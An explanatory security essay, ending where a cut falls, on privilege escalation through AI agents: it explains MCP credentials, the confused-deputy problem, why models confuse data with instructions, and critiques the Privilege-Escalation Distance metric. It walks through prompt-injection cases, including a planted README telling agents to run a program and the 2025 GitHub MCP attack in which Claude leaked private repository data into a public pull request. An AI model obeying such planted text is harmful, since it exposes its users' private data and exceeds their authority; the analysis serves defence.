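# Privilege escalation in AI agents: tool access, persistent memory and the distance from untrusted input to privileged action

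## Whose authority an AI agent uses

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools, read the results and choose its next step. The tools may search a mailbox, edit files, query a database or run commands on a computer. They work because a person or company has given the agent access, and the agent then acts with that person's or company's authority. For example, an employee may connect her email account, or a company may issue the agent a key to its customer records.

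The text that steers an agent can come from many more people than those who gave it access. Anyone who knows the address can send text to an agent that reads email, and anyone who can publish a web page can write text that a browsing agent may read. If that text leads the agent to open, send, change or run something the writer had no access to, the writer has gained privileges through the agent. Security engineers call this privilege escalation, a term they have long used for attacks on operating systems. An attack through an agent may not require a stolen password or a bug in the operating system.

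### One turn of the loop

Suppose an employee asks an assistant that has access to their mailbox and files to summarise an email from a supplier.

At each step, the harness, the software around the model, first builds the context, which is all the text the model receives for that step. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) lists the context's parts: a system prompt, in which the developer describes the agent's role and tools; the user's request; and the record of earlier tool calls and their results. Some agents also have persistent memory, which is text the agent stores in one session and can recall in later ones. The harness adds the recalled text to the context.

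From this, the model generates either an answer for the user or a proposed tool call. The proposal names a tool and its arguments, here the mail-reading tool and the message's identifier. It has no effect outside the model until the tool broker, the component that holds the credentials, executes or refuses it. The broker can check that the arguments have the right form and that the agent's permissions allow the call, and it can ask the user to confirm. If it executes the call, it attaches the employee's credential, and the mail server receives a valid request from the employee's account.

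The server returns the message, the harness appends it to the context below the employee's request, and the model runs again. In the simple case, the model then writes the summary and the loop ends. If it proposes another call, the broker handles that one in the same way. The agent may also save a note to memory, for instance that this supplier sends its invoices on the first of the month. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats memory as a kind of searchable database, from which the software retrieves entries that resemble the current request. A note can therefore turn up in the context of a different task weeks later.

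Ji and colleagues also write the agent as a function:

agent_a : c_a × P(E) → P(Θ) × R

Here c_a is the context of agent a. E is the set of possible inputs, such as a user's query, a tool's result or a passage from a database. Θ is the set of actions the agent can trigger, which are tool calls with their arguments and messages to other agents. R is the set of natural-language replies, and P means that several members of E or Θ can occur in one step. After each step the harness adds the new calls and the reply to c_a, and the round ends when the agent generates no further calls. A user's query and a tool's result are both members of E, so the function takes them in through the same argument, although each carries a label for its origin.

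*SoK*, a survey by Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), puts a critical security boundary between the model and whatever executes its proposals. The survey treats the model as an untrusted generator of code, whose output other software must validate before anything runs. It lists the broker, the credential store, the model's weights and the system prompt among the components whose failure would undermine the whole system. The broker can stop a malformed or forbidden call, but it has much less basis for stopping a well-formed call that the employee's own permissions allow.

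### Hosts, servers and the place of the credentials

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. Anthropic's announcement *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits when the fifth specification came out in July 2026.

The architecture page of the Model Context Protocol describes a system of hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user runs. It coordinates the model, assembles the context, enforces security policy and handles the user's consent. The host creates one client for each server, and that client exchanges messages only with that server. A server offers tools and can be a process on the user's machine or a remote service. The host therefore does the job of the harness. The broker's job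 is split, because the host decides whether a call may go ahead while the client or the server holds the credentials.

The design keeps servers apart. Each server should receive only the information it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server. But the host keeps the full conversation and combines the results from all the servers. Text from a web page can influence the next call to a file server, even though the web-search server has no channel to it, because the model receives both servers' results in one context.

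Where a credential is held depends on whether the server is remote or runs on the user's own machine. Under the optional November 2025 authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (2025), the client of a remote server holds an access token, a string that proves the user has granted certain rights. An authorisation server issues the token, after asking the user if necessary, and the client sends it with every request. The remote server must reject any token issued for a different service. A server on the user's own machine takes its credentials from its environment, the settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Under the July 2026 rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the client still makes requests on behalf of the person who owns the resource.

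The model does not need to see the credential in either arrangement. This keeps the credential secret but does little to control its use, because any text that induces the model to make a call can use the token's permissions without exposing the token. The server checks only that the token is valid, that it is meant for this server, and that its scopes (the named permissions attached to it) cover the request, and the token does not record whose text prompted the call.

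Under the same 2025 rules, clients should request only the scopes they need and ask for more as the need arises. If a server does not specify the scopes for a request, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list, because a general-purpose client rarely knows enough about a particular service to choose. That list is meant to be minimal. If the server's developer has included more, a client that follows the rules will request the extra scopes too, leaving the user or the authorisation server to trim the request.

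### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The advice to request few scopes applies least privilege, one of the design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, a program or user should hold only the permissions that the current task needs. Their main reason was to limit damage, since a program that goes wrong can harm only what it can reach. Least privilege also shortens an audit, because fewer programs could have misused any given permission. Another principle on the list, complete mediation, requires a check of authority at every access. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that such checks depend on a foolproof way to identify the source of every request.

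Agents fit badly with both principles. An employee may ask her assistant for anything, so it gets access in advance to whatever it might need. Kim and colleagues observe that agents by default run as a single principal (an entity to which a system grants permissions) with full access to all their tools and data at any time. They contrast this with a rule from browser security, under which a component may have at most two of three properties: exposure to untrusted data, an unsafe implementation and high privilege. An email assistant with access to private files handles untrusted data and has high privilege by design, and a model that may follow a stranger's instructions can hardly count as a safe implementation.

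Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic account of what happens when a program loses track of where its requests come from. It describes an incident some eleven years earlier at the timesharing company Tymshare. Customers there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it a licence to write files anywhere in that directory, which also held the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had its licence and let it write over the billing records.

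Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer who invoked it and its own licence, and no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Such a program is called a confused deputy because someone who lacks its legitimate authority can get the program to use that authority for them. Checking file names would have been a poor solution because customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, the billing file was only one of several sensitive files, and someone with proper access might want output in the compiler's directory. Tymshare tried a new system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

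Hardy preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder's right to an object. With capabilities, the customer gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of its name, and the customer has no ticket for the billing records.

The email assistant is also a deputy, and in a worse position than the compiler. The compiler accepted only a file name from the customer and put it to one use, whereas the assistant accepts free text that can change which tool it calls and on which object. The compiler acted for two parties, but the assistant's context may hold text by dozens of people, and the broker executes every resulting call with one employee's token. When the whole agent is the deputy, attackers don't need to steal an authorisation code. The current authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) apply Hardy's term to a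 narrower fault, in which attackers use stolen codes to exploit an MCP server that stands in front of another company's service.

### Why models do not reliably separate data from instructions

In an indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker does not have to be a user of the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an adversary who controls only some content, such as a web page or a document, and waits for an agent to fetch it.

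Ordinary computers can defend against the equivalent attack by marking a region of memory as data and refusing to execute anything in it, so an attacker who writes there cannot run a program from it. Kim and colleagues attribute prompt injection to the lack of any such mark in a language model. The model computes a likely continuation of the entire context the agent supplies, and every token can contribute to the result, whoever wrote it. A harness can label the parts of the context, but the labels are themselves input. Developers can also train a model to give the user's text precedence, which changes how probable a response is without ruling it out.

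Ji and colleagues tested an attack on SecAlign, a method that fine-tunes models to resist injection. In a simulated smart home, they combined the owner's harmless request with an attacker's request to open the front door, and they report that the attack remained highly feasible in practice. They tested only one scenario, and the attacker's text was next to the owner's in a single prompt, which is hard for any defence to handle. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would follow injected instructions in a clearly labelled tool result.

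Some risk of prompt injection may always remain, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose view McHugh (2026) reports in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*. The centre considers the popular comparison with SQL injection dangerous. In an SQL injection, the attacker types database commands into a field meant for plain data, such as a name. Programmers prevent the attack by sending their own command and the field's contents to the database separately. The centre sees no such remedy for current language models, which only predict the next token, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

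Even perfectly separating instructions from data would not solve the whole problem, because people want agents to act on what they read. Kim and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to find the installation guide for a program and follow it. If the search returns a guide that an attacker wrote, the agent may run the attacker's commands while doing exactly what the user requested. They call this data injection and distinguish it from prompt injection. The guide contains no orders addressed to the agent, which follows it because the user asked it to.

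### Three meanings of escalation

Operating-system security distinguishes vertical from horizontal privilege escalation. In vertical escalation, an ordinary user gains higher rights, up to those of root, the account that controls a Unix-like machine. In horizontal escalation, a user gains access to the resources of another user at the same level. Ji and colleagues recount that attackers escalate their privileges on Unix-like machines by exploiting bugs in programs or in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Some cases on Android phones look more like escalation in AI agents. An app without permission to read the phone's location can get the location through the settings app, which has that permission. Two apps can also combine their rights, so that one reads a password and passes it to the other, which has internet access.

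Privilege escalation through an agent can be horizontal or vertical. It is horizontal when one employee plants text in a shared document that leads a colleague's assistant to open the colleague's private files. The smart home attack described by Ji and colleagues is closer to vertical, because a guest who is allowed to leave messages tries to gain the owner's control of the front door.

Writers on agents use the word "escalation" in at least three senses. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define it relative to the attacker's own rights, as using the agent's privileges to do something the attacker could not do directly. Kim and colleagues use the word in nearly the same sense.

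Ji and colleagues go by the user's task. For a query q, they take T_q ⊆ Θ to be the minimal set of calls and messages that the query requires. An agent escalates if, at any point in the round, it generates an action τ for which

τ ∉ T_q

The test covers arguments as well as tools, so opening the wrong email counts as escalation even when the task required opening an email. They derive five routes to escalation from the members of E and Θ: a malicious user's prompt, a tool result, a retrieved document, a message from another agent, and a direct action by an untrustworthy third-party agent.

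In research on jailbreaks, escalation has a looser meaning and can refer to getting a model to produce something it was trained to refuse. McHugh, who works for the security company Preamble, calls this alignment bypass and distinguishes it from capability abuse, in which an agent uses permissions it already has. A single attack may involve both. The distinction is still useful because a model can misuse a mailbox without producing anything it was trained to refuse, and a chatbot with no tools can be jailbroken without affecting anyone's data.

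In the earlier example, an employee asks the assistant to summarize a supplier's email. Suppose the email contains text meant for the assistant, which then finds a contract among the employee's files and forwards it to the sender. T_q contains only the call that reads the email, so opening the contract and sending it both fall outside T_q. Both actions also count as privilege escalation under the test of the attacker's rights, because the sender had no right to open the contract or send mail from the employee's account. The jailbreak sense does not apply, because forwarding a contract is an ordinary office request that the model had no reason to refuse.

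If the email is innocent, the assistant might still look up today's date with a clock tool before writing the summary, even though the summary doesn't need it. This counts as escalation under τ ∉ T_q but not under the attacker's-rights definition, since no outsider shaped the call and anyone may know the date. Ji and colleagues narrow the gap between the definitions by assuming that agents escalate only under the influence of adversarial input, but that assumption concerns the setting, and the formula itself has no term for an attacker.

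The definitions also disagree about the installation guide, but in the opposite direction. The user asked the agent to follow the guide, so running its commands arguably belongs to T_q, but the guide's author is now running code on a machine they had no access to. Whether the commands belong to T_q depends on whether the user meant "follow what you find" or "install the program safely". Ji and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They leave T_q to an oracle, an imagined source of correct answers, and note that in practice T_q is often unknown in advance.

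The attacker's-rights definition is better for comparing cases, and "escalation" has that sense from here on. It depends on who could write the text that prompted a call and what that person was allowed to do. Permission settings can usually show that person's rights. Identifying who could write the text can be harder, because every token in the context may have contributed to the call, but it is still a question about events, whereas determining T_q requires judging the minimum a request needed. The definition also fits Hardy's compiler, which went wrong by using its own authority instead of the user's.

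It also provides the two endpoints for Privilege-Escalation Distance, which counts the steps from an untrusted input to a privileged action. Untrusted input is content that someone other than the authorised user or operator can write. A privileged action is a tool call that reads, changes, sends or runs something to which the source of the instruction has no right. Whether a call is privileged therefore depends on where the instruction came from. Forwarding the contract is routine when the employee asks for it, but it is a privileged action when the instruction comes from the supplier's email.

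Under this definition, an agent that deletes a folder its owner needs through its own misjudgement, with no outsider involved, has not escalated its privileges. Under the minimal-set test, it would have.

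## Privilege-Escalation Distance: counting the steps

An operator who knows which outsiders can write text that reaches an agent, and which of the agent's actions those outsiders have no right to, can draw the routes from the text to the actions and count the steps in each. Dehghantanha and Homayoun proposed such a count in March 2026 as one of several measures of agent security, and named it Privilege-Escalation Distance (PED). Most of their measures come from tests, such as Unsafe Action Rate, the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks a policy. PED comes from a diagram of the system, so an operator can calculate it before anyone has attacked the agent, or even before the agent is running.

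### The definition

The diagram is a directed graph, written G = (V, E). V is the set of nodes, which are stages in the agent's pipeline, and E is the set of edges, which are arrows between nodes. An arrow from A to B means that the system allows A to influence B. Some of the nodes are untrusted inputs, which make up the set U, and some are privileged actions, which make up the set Π. For an input u and an action π, dist_G(u, π) is the number of arrows on the shortest route from u to π that follows the arrows' direction. PED is the smallest of these numbers:

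PED = min_{u ∈ U, π ∈ Π} dist_G(u, π)

Suppose an agent reads emails and web pages, and can delete files and make payments. That gives four pairs of input and action. If their shortest routes have 3, 4, 4 and 6 arrows, PED is 3. It would still be 3 if the other three routes were twice as long.

Unless the analyst specifies otherwise, Dehghantanha and Homayoun count every edge as one step and treat the graph as static for a given deployment. Adding a tool or a source of documents therefore requires a new graph, but wording an attack more cleverly doesn't change the count. They state that a higher PED indicates more barriers to escalation and advise developers to report it for an agent's critical effects before launch.

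The paper does not test that claim. Its benchmarking method lists PED among the reported measures, but the paper gives no PED value for any system, real or simulated, and does not compare PED with how often attacks succeed. The link between a longer distance and a safer agent is so far only a reasonable intuition.

They propose to calculate their measures from execution logs. This works well for rates but less well for PED, because a log records only the routes that text took during a test, whereas E is supposed to contain every route the system allows. If no test used the shortest route, a count from logs can be too high, and an operator would think the agent is safer than it is.

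The count also depends on how finely the analyst divides the system, so the same agent can have different counts. In one of the paper's examples, a web page under an attacker's control leads the model to generate a harmful command, which changes a system file. That route has two edges as described, three if the analyst adds a node for the tool broker, and four if the analyst also adds one for the planner, an optional component of the paper's pipeline that breaks a request into steps.

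### A convention for counting

To make cases comparable, the counts from here on follow a fixed convention that is not part of Dehghantanha and Homayoun's proposal. Each edge is one move between any two of these nodes: the source where the outsider left the text, an agent's context, its persistent memory, another agent's context, the tool broker, and the executed action. The model is not a node because the edge from the context to the broker represents its work. If the agent stores text in one session and recalls it in another, the later context is a new node.

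An automatic check inside the broker adds no edge, because the broker is already a node. If the broker must wait for a person's approval, the approval counts as a node and adds one edge. This choice is somewhat arbitrary, as any alternative would be.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's formula uses one set of privileged actions, Π, for all inputs. But whether an action is privileged depends on who wrote the instruction, so the convention also departs from the formula by counting a pair of u and π only if the author of u has no right to π.

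Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example of a coding assistant shows how to count the steps. The assistant has web access and a shell, which runs commands on the user's computer. The user asks it to find popular Python projects and set one up. The assistant reads a list, picks a project and downloads it, along with its README, the file that introduces the project to users. An attacker has added text to the README instructing AI agents to fetch and run a program. If the model follows those instructions, it proposes a shell command, and the broker executes it.

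README → context → broker → executed shell command

The route has three edges, so its PED is 3. The harness adds the README to the context, the model proposes the command, and the broker takes the last step.

Suppose the developer now requires the user to approve every shell command:

README → context → broker → user's approval → executed shell command

This route has four edges, but PED rises to 4 only if the approval covers every privileged action. If the assistant can overwrite the user's files without asking, the route from the README through the context and the broker to a file write has three edges, so PED stays at 3.

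If the developer removes the shell instead, the assistant still has web access, and a web request can send text out as well as bring it in. If the context also contains the company's unpublished code, a request that sends this code to an outside address is a privileged action, and PED is again 3. If the context holds only public text and the assistant has no other tools, there is no route from the README to a privileged action. PED is then infinite, because the distance between unconnected nodes is infinite by convention.

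An infinite PED has the clearest meaning: if the graph is complete, an outsider cannot reach a privileged action, however the model responds to the outsider's text. A finite PED is harder to interpret because it doesn't measure how likely that text is to lead to a privileged action.

Drawing a complete graph is hard, even in the small example of the coding assistant. The user asked the assistant to set up the project, which means running the project's own setup program. An attacker who controls the project could put harmful code in that program, and the code would run when the assistant did what the user asked, without ever passing through the model's context. That route has one edge, directly from the source to the executed action. An analyst who draws only the text that the model reads will get a PED of 3, while one who also draws the setup program will get 1. Because PED is a minimum,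 a missing edge can make it much too high but never too low.

### What shortest paths missed on computer networks

Security researchers were measuring distances on graphs long before there were AI agents. *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics Using Attack Graphs* (Abraham and Nair, 2015) traces one of the earliest mathematical models to 1994, when Dacier and a colleague published work on privilege graphs. *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security* (Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche) explains that each node in such a graph is a set of privileges, such as those of one user. An arrow from X to Y means that someone with X's privileges has a method of obtaining Y's.

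Some of the arrows are flaws, such as a password that is easy to guess. Others come from useful features. A Unix user can list people who may use her account without a password, which is safer than telling them the password. But if Ann lists Ben, and Ben lists Carl, then Carl can get into Ann's account through Ben's, although Ann never trusted Carl. The danger comes from combining two permissions that may each be sensible, as it often does with an agent's tools.

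By the late 1990s, researchers could use computers to generate attack graphs, which show how an attacker could combine a network's weaknesses to reach a target. The shortest-path metric is the smallest number of edges between the attacker's starting point and the target, so it is the direct predecessor of PED. *Threat Modelling in Internet of Things (IoT) Environment Using Dynamic Attack Graphs* (Salayma, 2023) gives two reasons for using this metric: attackers want to spend little effort, and every additional step gives the defender a chance to detect them.

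Ortalo and colleagues were not satisfied with the first of these reasons, because attackers would have to know the whole graph to choose the shortest path, and they would need the privileges it describes to learn the whole graph. This objection matters less for agents. An outsider who plants text in a README does not have to choose a route, because the agent's loop carries the text from one stage to the next. Attackers can also install a widely sold agent to see which tools it offers.

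Other faults of the metric carry over to agents in full. One is that the length of the shortest path gives no information about how many paths there are. Salayma's worked example is a patient who walks into a clinic with a smartphone and a smartwatch, both of which can connect over Bluetooth to devices nearby. The target is the clinic's database server. Salayma calculated the paths from the phone to the server on each floor:

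| Patient's location | Edges on the shortest path | Number of paths |
|---|---|---|
| Floor 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Floor 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Floor 3 | no path | 0 |

Floor 2 is the most dangerous when measured by path length, but floor 1 has the most paths. The two measures agree only about floor 3, where none of the clinic's computers has Bluetooth and the firewall blocks the phone's other connections. The clinic is imaginary, so no real attacks can show which ranking of the first two floors is right. Salayma points out that the number of paths can also mislead. If each of ten paths in one network takes twenty times the effort of the only path in another, the network with one path is less secure.

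Salayma's path lengths also depend on which nodes are counted. The paths alternate between conditions (such as having an ordinary user's rights on a machine) and exploits (the attacks that lead from one condition to the next), and Salayma counts both. Counting only the exploits would halve every path, giving 3 for floor 1 and 2 for floor 2, so the order of the floors would stay the same. In an agent, however, a planner or a filter may be on some routes and not on others, so including or omitting it could change which route is shortest.

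Ortalo and colleagues developed an alternative that does respond to additional paths. They assume that the probability of completing one attack step with an amount of effort e is

P(e) = 1 − exp(−λe)

where λ is the success rate of that step, so the average effort for the step is 1/λ. They then calculate the average effort an attacker needs to reach the target. In one version of the model, the attacker keeps all untried attacks open at every stage and is not committed to a single path. Suppose there are two separate paths of two steps each, and λ is 1 for every step. The shortest path takes an average effort of 2, whether or not the other path exists. With both paths open, their formula gives an average of 1.25. The second path has made the attack considerably easier while leaving the shortest distance unchanged.

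A related fault is that the shortest path often stays the same when defences improve. Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, studied a university network of 300 machines before and after micro-segmentation, which divides a network into small groups of machines and puts firewall rules around each group. They fed the results of a vulnerability scan and the firewall rules into a program that generates attack graphs, and then compared the graphs:

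| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shortest attack paths | about 1.6 million | 3,455 |
| Average length of these paths | 5 | 10 |
| Length of the very shortest | 2 | 2 |
| Number of paths of that length | 359 | 265 |

The length of the shortest path is the closest equivalent to PED, because both are minimums over all starting points and all targets. The university's shortest path did not get longer, although nearly all the paths had disappeared and the remaining ones were twice as long on average.

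These figures come from one network's attack graph, not from actual attacks, so they do not show how many attacks the firewalls would stop. One of the paper's four authors also works for ditno, a company that sells micro-segmentation. Basta and colleagues estimated the probability that an attacker would compromise each machine, and it improved by only about 20 per cent on average because the machines still had the same vulnerabilities. The minimum did not show this improvement.

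The problem is likely to be worse for agents than for networks. By the convention above, a single agent that reads outsiders' text and has at least one privileged tool will usually have a PED of 3. If it had 40 privileged tools and lost 39 of them, its PED would still be 3. The PED would also be 3 for a mail assistant or a coding assistant, whether the model was weak or strong. An approval step that covers everything raises it to 4, and a route that bypasses the model can lower it to 1, but there are few values in between to distinguish ordinary agents.

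This limits what people can use PED for. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) names two practical uses of a security metric: comparing two systems, and comparing one system at two different times. Two systems may get different PEDs only because two analysts drew them differently, and one system may keep the same PED through a year of real improvements. Ortalo and colleagues intended their measure mainly for following a single system over time, and they wanted it to be sensitive to any change that affects security. PED changes only when a change to the system closes the last of the shortest routes or opens a shorter one.

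### Steps that are not equally hard

Counting edges also treats every step as equally difficult. Suppose one agent has a three-step route, and an attack passes each step with probability 0.1. The attack completes the route with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. Another agent has a five-step route, and the attack passes each step with probability 0.9, so it completes the route with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The second agent has a higher PED, but the attack is almost 600 times as likely to succeed against it.

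Such large differences are plausible because many edges in an agent's graph are not barriers. An edge in a network attack graph usually stands for something the attacker has to accomplish, such as guessing a password, whereas the edges in the coding assistant's graph stand for routine operations. Once the assistant has chosen the project, the harness adds the README to the context. The broker executes any well-formed command that the user's permissions allow. The model's resistance to following the planted text may be the only barrier, even though the distance is three. Handing a request to a second agent adds another edge, even if that agent does whatever it is asked and has wider permissions.

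There is a standard repair, which is to give each edge e a weight

w(e) = −ln p(e)

where p(e) is the probability that an attack gets past that edge after reaching it. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total weight of a route is −ln of the product of its probabilities. The route with the smallest total is therefore the one an attack is most likely to complete. The weights are never negative, so ordinary shortest-path algorithms can find it. If the weighted distance is d, the probability of completing the route is exp(−d).

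In the example above, the three hard steps weigh 2.30 each, for a total of 6.91, and the five easy steps weigh 0.105 each, for a total of 0.53. The weighted distance therefore ranks the two agents correctly.

The weights also make an approval step add more distance when it stops a larger share of harmful commands. If a user approves 95 out of 100 harmful commands, the step adds 0.05 to the distance, and if she approves 10 out of 100, it adds 2.30. The unit count adds 1 in both cases. A check that never fails has p = 0 and an infinite weight, which is the same as removing the edge, and a check that never stops anything has a weight of 0.

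None of this was new in 2026. Ortalo and colleagues weighted the arrows in their privilege graphs by effort, and Phillips and Swiler, in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, looked for attack paths with a high probability of success or low effort for the attacker. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's definition allows edges to have different weights, so the weighted version is an extension of PED. Without weights, as in its default form, PED is cruder than the measures it descends from.

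Enoch, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis*, describe an example network that shows what the weights add and what they leave out. An attacker on the internet wants to reach a database, h7, and can do so by three routes. Every machine has one vulnerability and a probability that an attacker will compromise it. Multiplying the probabilities along each route gives these results:

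| Machines on the route | Length | Probability | −ln of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h3, h4, h7 | 4 | 0.030 | 3.51 |
| h2, h5, h7 | 3 | 0.143 | 1.94 |
| h2, h6, h7 | 3 | 0.109 | 2.21 |

The two routes of length 3 tie in the unit count, but the one through h5 is somewhat easier when the steps are weighted. The weighted distance describes only the best route, however. If an attacker can try all three routes and the machines fail independently, the probability of reaching the database is about 0.17, compared with 0.143 for the best route alone. Treating the three routes as independent would give 0.26, which is too high because all of them end at h7 and two begin at h2. To account for multiple paths, an analyst needs to know which steps they share.

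The probabilities are the weak point. In their example, Enoch and colleagues calculate each one by dividing the vulnerability's severity score on a standard ten-point scale by ten, so a score of 9.3 becomes a probability of 0.93. That is convenient for a demonstration, but a severity score doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. No comparable score exists for an agent's move from a context to a proposed tool call.

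Multiplying the probabilities gives the correct result if each p is the probability of passing a step given that the attack has passed all the earlier ones. But a developer is likely to test each check separately and multiply the results, which assumes that the checks fail independently. Suppose a model follows one in ten planted instructions, and a second model that reviews its proposals misses one in ten harmful ones. If the failures are independent, one attack in a hundred gets through. However, text that misleads one language model may well mislead another. If half of the attacks that fool the first model also fool the reviewer, five in a hundred get through.

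Estimating p is harder still when attackers adapt. Ortalo and colleagues saw no direct way to validate their measure, because real attacks were too rare and attacks by a hired team might not resemble them. A developer can easily run thousands of test attacks on an agent, but the result is the success rate of those particular attacks. An outsider who knows about a defence will look for text that gets past it, so the relevant p is the success rate of the best text the outsider can find. A fixed set of tests can only give a lower bound on it.

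The probabilities also change over time. Abraham and Nair give the example of two Java vulnerabilities. One had the highest possible exploitability score, 10.0, but they lowered it to 8.5 because nobody had yet published a working exploit. The other kept its score of 8.6 because exploits were widely available, so it was the easier of the two to use at that time. Similarly, a newly published technique for misleading a particular model can suddenly raise p for every agent that runs on it, without changing the graph.

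Outsiders can often try more than once, so a route that an attack completes with probability 0.001 is less safe than it looks. If someone sends a thousand emails and each has an independent 0.001 chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since a text that failed yesterday will probably fail today, but the attacker can vary the text. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend running several trials of each test case and suggest counting a case as a success for the attacker if any trial succeeds. This is closer to what an operator needs to know than the average success rate.

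Dehghantanha and Homayoun take a more cautious approach and tell operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Taken literally, this means setting p to 1 for the move from the context to the broker instead of estimating it, so the model adds nothing to the distance. For the coding assistant, all the remaining distance would have to come from limits on what the harness lets into the context and what the broker or the user lets out. This will overstate the danger for a model that resists most attacks, but the operator controls those limits and can often check them by reading code. Setting p to 1 is also the only choice that remains valid when someone finds a better attack.

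### Harm that takes two actions

Better weights do not help when the harm depends on two actions together. In the case of the supplier's email, opening the contract and sending a message from the employee's account were both privileged actions, and each is three moves from the email:

email → context → broker → contract opened

email → context → broker → message sent

PED is therefore 3. But the supplier gets the contract only if the assistant opens it and then sends the supplier a message containing its text. The full sequence takes six moves: the email enters the context, the model proposes opening the contract, the broker opens it, the contract's text enters the context, the model proposes the message, and the broker sends it.

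Adding a node for the leak itself, with arrows from both "contract opened" and "message sent", would not solve the problem. The leak requires both actions, but a path enters each node by a single arrow, so the shortest-path distance to the leak would be four, as though either action were enough.

Some models of network attacks can express this. Enoch and colleagues combine a graph of the machines with a small tree for each machine, whose AND and OR gates show which vulnerabilities an attacker must exploit together and which are alternatives. An analyst could put an AND gate before the leak and count the moves in the smallest set that satisfies it, instead of the steps in the shortest path. For the supplier's email, the count would be six. This count would no longer be PED as Dehghantanha and Homayoun define it, and it gets harder to calculate as the number of gates grows.

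Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe attacks of this kind under the name "cross-tool pivot". In one of their examples, an attacker uses a messaging tool to obtain a credential by deception, and a cloud tool later uses that credential. They note that such attacks are hard to detect because the individual steps can look harmless. Their formula can't represent these attacks because it treats each privileged action as a separate endpoint and takes only the distance to the nearest one. It also ignores how much an outsider gains at an endpoint, which needs a separate measure.

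The difference matters when an operator chooses a defence. Suppose the company stops the assistant from sending anything outside the company but still lets it open files. The supplier's email can no longer cause the contract to leak, but it can still lead the assistant to open the file. The shortest route to a privileged action still has three edges, so PED is unchanged even though the company has prevented the leak.

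## From a public issue to private code: the GitHub tool server in 2025

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which hold each project's files and their history. Anyone can read a public repository, and anyone with an account can post an issue there to report a bug or ask for a change. Only the owner and people the owner has let in can read a private repository. GitHub's MCP server gives agents tools to read repositories and issues and to propose changes to files. On 26 May 2025, the Zurich security company Invariant Labs disclosed an attack in which a single issue led an agent with these tools to publish its user's private information (*GitHub MCP Exploited*, 2025).

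### One request about open issues

Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used a GitHub account with one public repository, which held a simple Pacman game, and several private ones containing personal projects and information about the account's owner. They connected the account to Anthropic's Claude Desktop and used Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. They opened an issue in the Pacman repository with instructions for any agent that read it. Then, acting as the owner, they asked Claude to look at the repository's open issues.

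Claude went through the issues until it reached the planted one. It then read from the private repositories and opened a pull request in the Pacman repository. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's files, and anyone can read it if the repository is public. This one contained the owner's salary and plan to move to South America, along with details of the private repositories.

Invariant Labs reports one successful demonstration, on accounts set up for the purpose, and gives no attack success rate, so its post shows that the attack can work but not how often. The company also sells software for detecting such attacks and recommends it in the same post. Still, it published the full record of the agent's calls. It found no bug in the server's code, and its main argument, that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server alone, doesn't depend on how often the attack succeeds.

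GitHub does not seem to have replied publicly. In *Exfil through an approved tool*, Arora found no response from the company and no entry for the attack in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In August 2025, a user filed a report reproducing the problem, but it went stale without an official answer.

### Whose authority each step used

| Step | Authority | Why the check passed |
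|---|---|---|
| The attacker posts an issue | The attacker's own account | Anyone on GitHub may post issues in a public repository |
| The agent reads the issue | The owner's token | Anyone may read a public repository |
| The agent reads private repositories | The owner's token | The owner may read them |
| The agent opens a pull request | The owner's token | The owner may change the public repository |
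| The attacker reads the pull request | None needed | The repository is public |

The attacker never obtained the token or exceeded the rights of an ordinary GitHub user. The agent made the three calls in the middle of the table, and each was a valid request from the owner's account. *Attack via GitHub MCP server* (heise online) likewise explains that the agent can also access private data because the server works on the user's account.

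Invariant Labs does not specify the server's token type. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* describes it as a personal access token, a string that a user generates so that a program can act for them, and blames its overly broad permissions. Whatever its type, the one token gave access to both the public repository and the private ones. GitHub could check whether the owner was allowed to read a private file, but not whether the request came from a stranger's issue. The same problem arose with Hardy's compiler, which had a licence to write in its own directory.

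Checking tool names against an approved list would not have stopped the attack either because, as Arora points out, the agent used only tools that the user had approved. The problem was the combination of the tool, the repository and the text that had prompted the call.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, which gives the user a chance to judge it in context. A user who had asked about a Pacman game and then saw a request to open a private repository would have had good reason to refuse. But Invariant Labs believes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does, although it offers no figures.

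### Two short routes and one long one

With "Always Allow" switched on, the graph has two routes from the issue to a privileged action:

public issue → context → broker → private repository read

public issue → context → broker → pull request opened

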